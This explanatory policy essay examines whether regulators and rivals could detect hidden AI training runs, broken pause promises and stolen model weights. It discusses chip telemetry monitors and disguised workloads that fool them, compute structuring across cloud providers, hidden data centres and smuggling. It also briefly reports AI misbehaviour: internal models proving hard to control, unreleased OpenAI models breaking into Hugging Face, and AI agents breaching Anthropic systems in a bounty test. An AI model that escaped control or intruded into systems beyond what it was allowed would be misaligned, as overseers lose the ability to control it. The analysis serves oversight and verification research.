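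A training run of 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold, takes about 35 million chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm 90% of the register, about 22 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for a run of that size. But a run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes only 3.5 million chip-hours, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chip-hours. The unexplained chip-hours also add up over time. After five months, confirming 90% of the register leaves enough of them for a run of 10^26 operations.

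Another option is to make some data centres unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for practical exchange of the far larger updates that chips share during training. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 28 hours. Developers can compress updates, so the slow link would make training much slower but not impossible.

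### Runs split between cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so those partners could, in principle, count the computation. A developer that wanted to hide a large run might split it between several providers. The whole run would still count legally, but each provider would see only a total below the threshold.

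Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this tactic compute structuring. They cite Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that the authorities could detect it if each cloud host could reliably tell what kind of work its chips were doing. A host already knows from its bills how many chip-hours a customer has used. It would also have to recognise which of those hours were used for training, establish who the customer really is, and report the total to a body that adds up the reports from every host.

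Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally between three providers, and each provider has a 90% chance of recognising its share as training. If the regulator acts only when the reported total passes 10^26, it needs all three reports, and the chance of getting them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If it asks questions whenever at least two providers report large runs by the same customer, the chance rises to 97%. Setting the reporting threshold well below the legal one is therefore an easy way to improve detection, as long as the customer has not rented under several names.

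This arrangement has gaps. Some developers, including Google and xAI, train models in their own data centres, with no outside host. Some cloud providers have also invested billions of dollars in the developers they serve, and would lose money by exposing them.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a host could recognise training without seeing the customer's code, data or model. Nvidia's chips continually report their physical state, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and data traffic. Reading these figures once a second does not measurably slow the work. They collected nine such readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, answering queries with finished models, and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier to distinguish training from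 the other work.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on ordinary workloads. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

The result is encouraging for cloud providers, but the experiments were small. They used about 117 chip-hours in total, on machines with at most eight chips, whereas a run above the Californian threshold takes tens of millions of chip-hours on thousands of linked chips. The classifier also did worse on types of chip that were not in its training data, although it usually stayed above 90% when both the training chips and the new ones were data-centre chips. If the data-centre operator is the suspect, the readings are useful only when the hardware prevents the operator from changing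 them.

### Why most alarms would be false

An accuracy of 98% sounds like enough to convict someone. It is far from enough when violations are rare. Suppose that a monitoring system flags 98% of violations and 2% of innocent workloads, and that one workload in 1,000 is a violation. Out of 100,000 workloads, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 98 | 2 | 100 |
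| Innocent workloads | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The system raises 2,096 alarms, but only 98 (4.7%) are real, so inspectors would have to investigate about 21 alarms for each violation they found. With the 98.9% and 3.1% that Rahman and Tajdari measured, about 3% of alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real falls further if the rules deter people. If only one workload in 100,000 is a violation, about one alarm in 2,000 is real. Inspectors who have chased hundreds of false alarms may well stop taking alarms seriously, and a cheat can expect to benefit.

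If a second check on the flagged workloads has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it confirms 96 of the 98 violations and only 40 of the 1,998 innocent workloads, so 71% of the confirmed alarms are real. To be independent, the second check has to use different evidence, such as the operator's records or a re-run of part of the work. An innocent program whose power readings resemble those of training will keep resembling it however long the monitor watches.

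Large runs also give inspectors more evidence than a single flagged chip. Inspectors can avoid most random errors by ignoring isolated alarms and responding only when thousands of chips appear to be training together for weeks, which few innocent workloads would do. But they may then respond too late, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can pass 10^26 operations in 15 days.

An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for records. It makes someone more likely to notice a run, but does little to help prove that the run broke the rules.

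### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these methods applies to a data centre that inspectors don't know about. One way to look for such sites is to search satellite images, which Epoch AI does to find data centres. 404 Media reports that cooling equipment is one of the clearest signs. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the coolers stand around the building or on its roof. Researchers count the coolers and their fans to estimate how much power the site uses, and from that they can estimate the number of chips.

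The method is best at finding very large sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss obscure data centres, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a cluster of 10,000 draws 14 megawatts. That cluster can cross the Californian threshold in five months, but it draws only a seventh of the power at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes more reliable. A government could also put it inside a factory or a military base, where heat and heavy power use would attract less attention.

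For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where it should be. They could do this now with cameras and regular counts. Future chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers at known places. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But this works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, since anyone with the key could answer from somewhere else.

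Informants can expose a site that satellites and chip records miss. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, a project with 200 such people has a 63% chance of exposure within the year, while one with 20 has a 10% chance. Data centres employ few people once they are running, but building one and getting its chips involves many more, so a hidden project is probably at greatest risk of exposure before training starts.

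### Chip smuggling as a test of detection

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. This smuggling is the best available evidence on how well governments can track chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. In a single cluster, that many chips could exceed 10^26 operations in a little over two days, but the smuggled chips are spread among many separate buyers.

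Indictments and press reports account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of one of its cofounders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Another large allegation involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

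Other investigators have found smuggled chips by looking at the buyers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, collected reports of an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and of smugglers who labelled their shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), a research group that specialises in illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Such a search would presumably miss a project that a government wanted to hide, because the government would not publish the contract.

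Epoch AI's study assumes a detection rate as an input to its estimate, with a central figure of 25% and a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based the central figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so quoting it as new evidence about AI chips would be circular.

The same study includes a separate estimate that is a better clue, because it doesn't assume how many smugglers the authorities catch. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. If the 300,000 in known allegations are all genuine, outsiders have noticed about 43% of the total. But the market estimate could be as high as 2.3 million, which would lower the share to 13%.

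Even the higher share would not mean that the authorities acted in time. According to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the arrest. Investigators knew something before the arrest, because the Commerce Department had already put some shipments on hold. Catching a smuggler often exposes past deliveries, so the authorities eventually detect more deliveries than they stop. For a compute threshold, the delay matters more than how many deliveries are eventually detected, since the chips in a single large delivery could finish a forbidden run within weeks.

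Smuggling may also be an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can advertise. If China had agreed to limits of its own, ordinary traders would have to hide from the Chinese authorities too, but a secret state project would have the authorities' help.

### How much could China hide?

The most detailed public estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation.

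The forecasters see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this 80% interval. They assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The estimated percentage applies on the day the deal begins and leaves out the chance of later discovery. Detection requires unambiguous evidence, so American officials might have strong suspicions and still count as having detected nothing.

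Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that inspectors could trace most of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. He writes that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of chips are in large data centres that states could declare.

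In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so between 200,000 and 2.8 million would be hidden. The smaller group of chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a week, and the larger in half a day. A hidden project could therefore easily cross today's legal thresholds, even if the most optimistic estimate is correct.

The forecasters claim instead that a hidden project would be too small to win. In their main example, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while openly declared projects have around 100 million for AI research. According to Alexander, they calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The scenario puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough at under 10%. By this standard, detection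 has to be good enough to keep cheating small, much as Nitze thought it acceptable for arms inspectors to miss a few missiles.

The smuggling record gives some reason to doubt the 1.4%. If Epoch AI is right, China had illegally obtained about 3% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. About half of that appears in known allegations, which leaves roughly 1.6% that nobody has publicly traced. The AI 2040 policies would be much stricter than today's export controls, so the 1.4% could still be right, but only if the United States enforces its rules far better than it has so far, and sales records are of limited use for that when the recorded buyer is a front company.

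Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan's supposedly trustless checks still require each state to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. The initial declaration is the weakest of these, because if a state leaves chips out of it, its later accounts will show no gap. Friedman also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist, although the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years.

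Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers what a cheat could do with a small number of chips. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, and an international body bans techniques it considers too dangerous. A hidden project could use all the banned techniques at once without having to invent them. If those techniques are powerful enough, the project would be far more capable than its number of chips suggests.

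The forecasters also assume that a cheater wants to win the race. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader objected that China might be content to slow the United States down. China could sign the deal, run a covert project with little chance of success, and still benefit from American restraint. The gain from cheating in the deterrence condition would then not depend on whether the hidden project succeeded.

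The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman, Scher and Thiergart did their work, is more confident about detection. It has proposed a stricter treaty that would also prohibit some research, and argues that supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make large projects hard to hide. That is plausible, but how small a project must be to escape notice is much less certain. The AI Futures Project says that its staff disagreed about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

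### When seeing every large run is not enough

A threshold on computation assumes that dangerous models need large, concentrated runs. Two technical trends are weakening that assumption.

In distributed training, chips at several sites work on the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that if an agreement banned large runs, cheats would have a reason to spread the work over many small data centres, and inspectors might then have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Training over slow, long-distance connections is still inefficient. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But mostly volunteers and small companies developed such runs, and a government could pay for better connections and tolerate more wasted computation.

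Spreading the work out also carries a risk for the cheat, because each additional site could be discovered. If one large site has a 30% chance of discovery in a year, dividing it into ten small ones lowers the overall chance of discovery only if each has less than a 3.5% chance.

The other trend is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years and 10^23 in ten. 1,000 H100s could then train it in a day and a half. The developer would not need to hide the run, because it would be far below the threshold. Alexander accepts that once a dangerous model can be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between distrustful states can be verified.

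Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may be able to prove that a run stayed below a given number of operations, but someone else has to establish that models below that number are safe. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But if California cut its threshold to a tenth of its current level, the 10,000-chip cluster would cross it in 15 days instead of 146, so inspectors would have less time to react. They would also have many more lawful projects to check, and a larger share of their alarms would be false.

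## Could a developer break a promise to pause without being seen?

Counting operations can show, at best, how much training a developer has done. A promise to pause may also cover research that needs very few chips and what the developer does with a finished model.

A promise to pause can forbid four activities: releasing a model, using it inside the company, training it further, and doing research towards a better one. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest for outsiders to see.

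| Forbidden activity | Who would know | What could reveal it to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | The release itself, on the same day |
| Internal deployment | Much of the technical staff, if the company uses the model heavily | A leak, an accident, or results that the public models could not have produced |
| Further training | The training team, and perhaps the data-centre operator | A leak, or chip and power readings, which don't show which model is in training |
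| Research | Possibly a handful of people | A leak or a publication |

It is debatable whether internal deployment or training is easier to detect. Hundreds of employees may use an unreleased model every day, while fewer people work on a training run. But if cloud providers had to report large runs, training would become easier to detect than internal deployment.

Research is by far the hardest activity to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform that many operations in about two days with 8-bit numbers, or just under four days with 16-bit numbers. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster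 of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a developer that wants to advance the frontier also has to run bigger tests, which are easier to notice.

An announced pause may cover only some of a company's work. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework. Outsiders could see that Astra was not on sale, but they had to take OpenAI's word for what other work had stopped.

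### What outsiders know about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the strongest models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

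If companies start keeping their best models in-house, outsiders will lose the most visible sign of a broken pause, the release of a better model. Outsiders have sometimes learned about unreleased models from what the models did. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. In both cases the company then confirmed which kind of model was responsible. A company breaking a pause could keep quiet about a proof, but it would find a break-in at another company harder to hide.

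Companies also disclose some internal models voluntarily. In August 2026, an Anthropic risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that seemed stronger than the company's best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

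The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The rule covers the risk that a model works against its developers and the risk from automated research. Because the deadline depends on Anthropic's own determination, the company may never disclose a model that it considers no riskier than the last one. However, its regular risk reports must cover any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

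The quarterly summaries of internal deployment risk that California requires are the closest officials come to seeing inside these companies. But they go to a state office, not the public, and they summarise the developer's own assessment.

### How Anthropic made and dropped its promise

None of this use of Model 2 broke a promise to pause, because Anthropic had withdrawn its promise six months earlier.

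Anthropic (2023) promised to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stricter safeguards. If the company became able to build stronger models before it could put the required safeguards in place, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computation or from better algorithms, and some of the deployment safeguards covered the company's own use of a model as well as its customers'. The promise therefore covered much more than public release. Anthropic called the promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British government's proposals.

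The promise had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, trace it to a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version of the policy widened the exception to cover a rival being about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

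Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version of the policy to contain the promise to pause. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that crossed it would need stronger security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. If thorough testing could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

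On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments needed to do so were "more subjective than we would like". As a further precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause.

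Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of problems. Its tests were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

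Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could force the company into very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has described strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

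The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised Anthropic for going back on its commitments and treated the change as a question of trust. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying one without adequate safeguards used to risk public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, and they doubt that admitting the danger in a risk report would bring the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. Even so, they view the new policy fairly positively, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

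Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, but Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both depend on what Anthropic can find out about its competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

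### When the developer judges whether to pause

Anthropic's old promise required a pause only if the company itself found that its safeguards had fallen behind its models, so a leaked photograph of a busy training cluster would not have shown a breach. Without that finding, an investigator could establish a breach only by showing that no reasonable developer would have read the test results as Anthropic did.

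Suppose, to take invented figures, that a pause would cost a developer $500 million and that a self-serving judgement has a 2% chance of being exposed and proved unreasonable. Admitting that a model has crossed the threshold would cost $500 million for certain, while denying it would cost less on average unless the sanction exceeded $25 billion. This incentive matters even if the developer doesn't lie, because when results are ambiguous, it can honestly reach the conclusion that suits it.

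In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Within days, OpenAI announced its partial pause. Outsiders could not compare the evidence behind the two announcements. Anthropic also acknowledged in its report that it was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

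The developer can also move the threshold. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold based on an entry-level researcher with a much higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the new threshold would not apply if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. The company said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. It published each change, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an unreleased model would have crossed the old threshold.

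A promise is easier to check if it depends on something other people can observe or decide. Examples include a fixed waiting period between models, which some have proposed, and a ruling by an outside body. Anthropic's policy says third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough. Under that arrangement, continuing to train a model after an unfavourable ruling would be a clear breach, though someone would still have to notice it.

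### Checking a pause between rivals

If AI companies won't pause alone for fear of their competitors, they would have to pause together, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios reported that by August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

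A lasting joint pause would probably have to restrict research as well as training. Otherwise, better algorithms would gradually make the permitted amount of computation more dangerous. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with such restrictions. Eight target covert projects, twelve cover organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five cover the use of declared chips. The other three are meant more to prevent the spread of dangerous models, methods and data than to verify compliance.

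Scher ranks the mechanisms informally, weighing their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research they still need. For detecting covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering first. Both already exist, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so governments would know roughly whom to watch.

For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. Another system could examine what people ask AI models to do and what the models produce, to catch models that are doing the research themselves. Inspectors would need proof that these systems had checked everything and had not been tricked. Having several employees sign statements that no forbidden research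 is under way would be much cheaper, but Scher expects this to fail against a competent cheat.

He also singles out code reviews for training runs on monitored chips. A covert team might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster and then need a large one to make full use of it. If the large clusters are under inspection, reviewers could notice a method that nobody had published or declared. The team would have to give up the method's main benefit or risk exposure. This check fails if the team has a hidden data centre big enough for the final training run, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

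Automation could also weaken the mechanism at the top of his list. A research project now needs chips and skilled people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems can do the work, a covert project may need little besides chips. In the earlier example of informants, replacing a team of 200 with 20 people who supervise AI researchers would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 63% to 10%.

A legal ban might reduce the number of attempts. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A ban would also matter less to a government with a secret project, since it could protect its researchers from prosecution. Some of the mechanisms also create dangers. For example, a state could suppress legitimate science or political opponents by using software that monitors researchers'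 computers.

### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

States that cannot agree on inspections might still restrain one another by force. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, to give its owner a decisive advantage. A state that saw a rival getting close to building it would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even missiles. Knowing this, neither state would race to build it.

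The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating after an attack. Sabotage would stop an offender from becoming too powerful to punish, because it would take away the gain before the offender could use it. Rivals would therefore have to detect the project while they could still stop it from succeeding.

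AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could see each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but advances in algorithms and data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. Senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress might also come in a sudden burst that ends before spies report it. Each intelligence service may also have to watch many laboratories at many sites.

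An observer may miss a real dash for dominance, or it may mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for one and attack it. Fear of the first mistake makes the second more likely. Suppose a government thinks losing the race would be 50 times as bad as the consequences of an attack, including retaliation. It would do better on average to attack whenever it thought the chance of a real dash was above 2%. Among projects that barely exceeded that threshold, about 49 out of 50 would be innocent.

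Mistaken attacks also reduce the reward for restraint, just as wrongful convictions do in the model of court errors. If rivals would sabotage 70% of real dashes and 30% of innocent programmes, a state that starts a dash raises its risk of sabotage by only 40 percentage points. A state that expects an attack anyway may race ahead or strike first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge some of these difficulties. They call for better communication and verification between the rivals, and for ways to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves consumers. They also suggest that AI could help with verification once development needs fewer chips or becomes less centralised. The AI Frontiers article objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. It recommends watching a wider range of signs, including new algorithms, the movement of skilled staff and energy use,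 and setting clear thresholds for action.

Detecting most of these signs would require spying, so each state would have to tolerate some espionage to let the other see that it was holding back. But a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the results.

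## Who finds out when model weights are stolen or security fails?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model without paying to train it. Inspectors can discover that nuclear material is missing by measuring what is left, but copying weights leaves the developer's originals in place. The developer can learn of the theft only from traces left during the copying or from what the thief later does with the weights.

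### What developers promise, and against which thieves

The White House commitments cover the security of unreleased weights, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect these weights. Neither sets a minimum level of protection. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, criticised SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for making "generic demands for incident reporting and abstract cyber defenses" in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a US government commission on China.

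RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* offers a more precise scale, with five security levels defined by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who put little effort into any one target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, level 4 most operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

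*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the same scale to the methods and know-how behind a model. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is also in documents, conversations and people's memories. Levels 1 and 2 amount to good ordinary practice. Level 3 adds measures such as an insider-threat programme and a divided network, while levels 4 and 5 may require isolated buildings, government vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. The scale describes what it would take to stop a given attacker, and RAND doesn't recommend a particular level.

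Suppose a developer promises level 3 security for its weights. It breaks the promise if it gives too many people access or stops checking its logs, but only its own security staff or an auditor would notice. A theft might not expose the lapse until months later, if at all.

A theft also doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise. A state agency could steal the weights from a company that had fully met level 3, because level 3 isn't strong enough to stop one. An investigator therefore has to establish both how the thief got in and how capable the thief was.

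### Why a theft may leave no trace

The size of the files is the thief's main problem. As IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and a large transfer is hard to hide. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

A thief can copy the files slowly. At 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte takes 116 days. The transfer is easy to miss on any one day, but the defenders have many days to notice it. If they had a 0.5% chance of spotting it each day, they would have a 44% chance of catching it before the thief finished.

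According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have remained undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. IAPS also expects AI companies to spend too little on security, because rivals and the public would suffer part of the harm from a theft.

Whether anyone discovers the theft afterwards depends on how the thief uses the model. If a company sold access to a stolen model, experienced users might recognise the model's behaviour. But they might assume it had been distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. Lohn notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet have accused Chinese developers of copying their models in this way. A government that used stolen weights only for its own spying or hacking would leave fewer clues.

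Lohn thinks China's motives for theft are growing. The strongest models now give an advantage in cyberattacks, and a rival can study an unreleased model only by stealing it. Keeping a model in-house, which some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have considered for safety reasons, could therefore make it a more attractive target. It would also make a stolen copy harder to recognise, because few outsiders would have seen the original.

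### Three intrusions that did not reach the weights

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read staff discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities because it believed the hacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. That belief may have been right, but no outside investigator had the chance to check it.

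OpenAI did go to the authorities in autumn 2026, after it found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) dates the discovery to around 30 September. The device was behind a television, plugged into its USB port, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). Baig's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to analyse the hardware and concluded that an employee had planted it only days earlier. The company fired the employee and called in the FBI, which arrested an engineer on 9 October.

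Officials believe a listening device found in an OpenAI conference room was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer arrested after the discovery has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The company could find the device because it was a physical object that stayed in the room. Someone who attended the meetings and remembered what people said would have left nothing to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists, who rated human spying highly feasible for attackers at every level.

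The third intrusion, at Anthropic, was a test by Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The agents reached meeting records, salary details and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models.

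Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials. It is unclear how much of the intrusion Anthropic would have found without Cathedral's report.

The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*. He considered them significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers' software better. A spy would not have reported the intrusion to Anthropic, so the public would have depended on the company to notice and disclose it.

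### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

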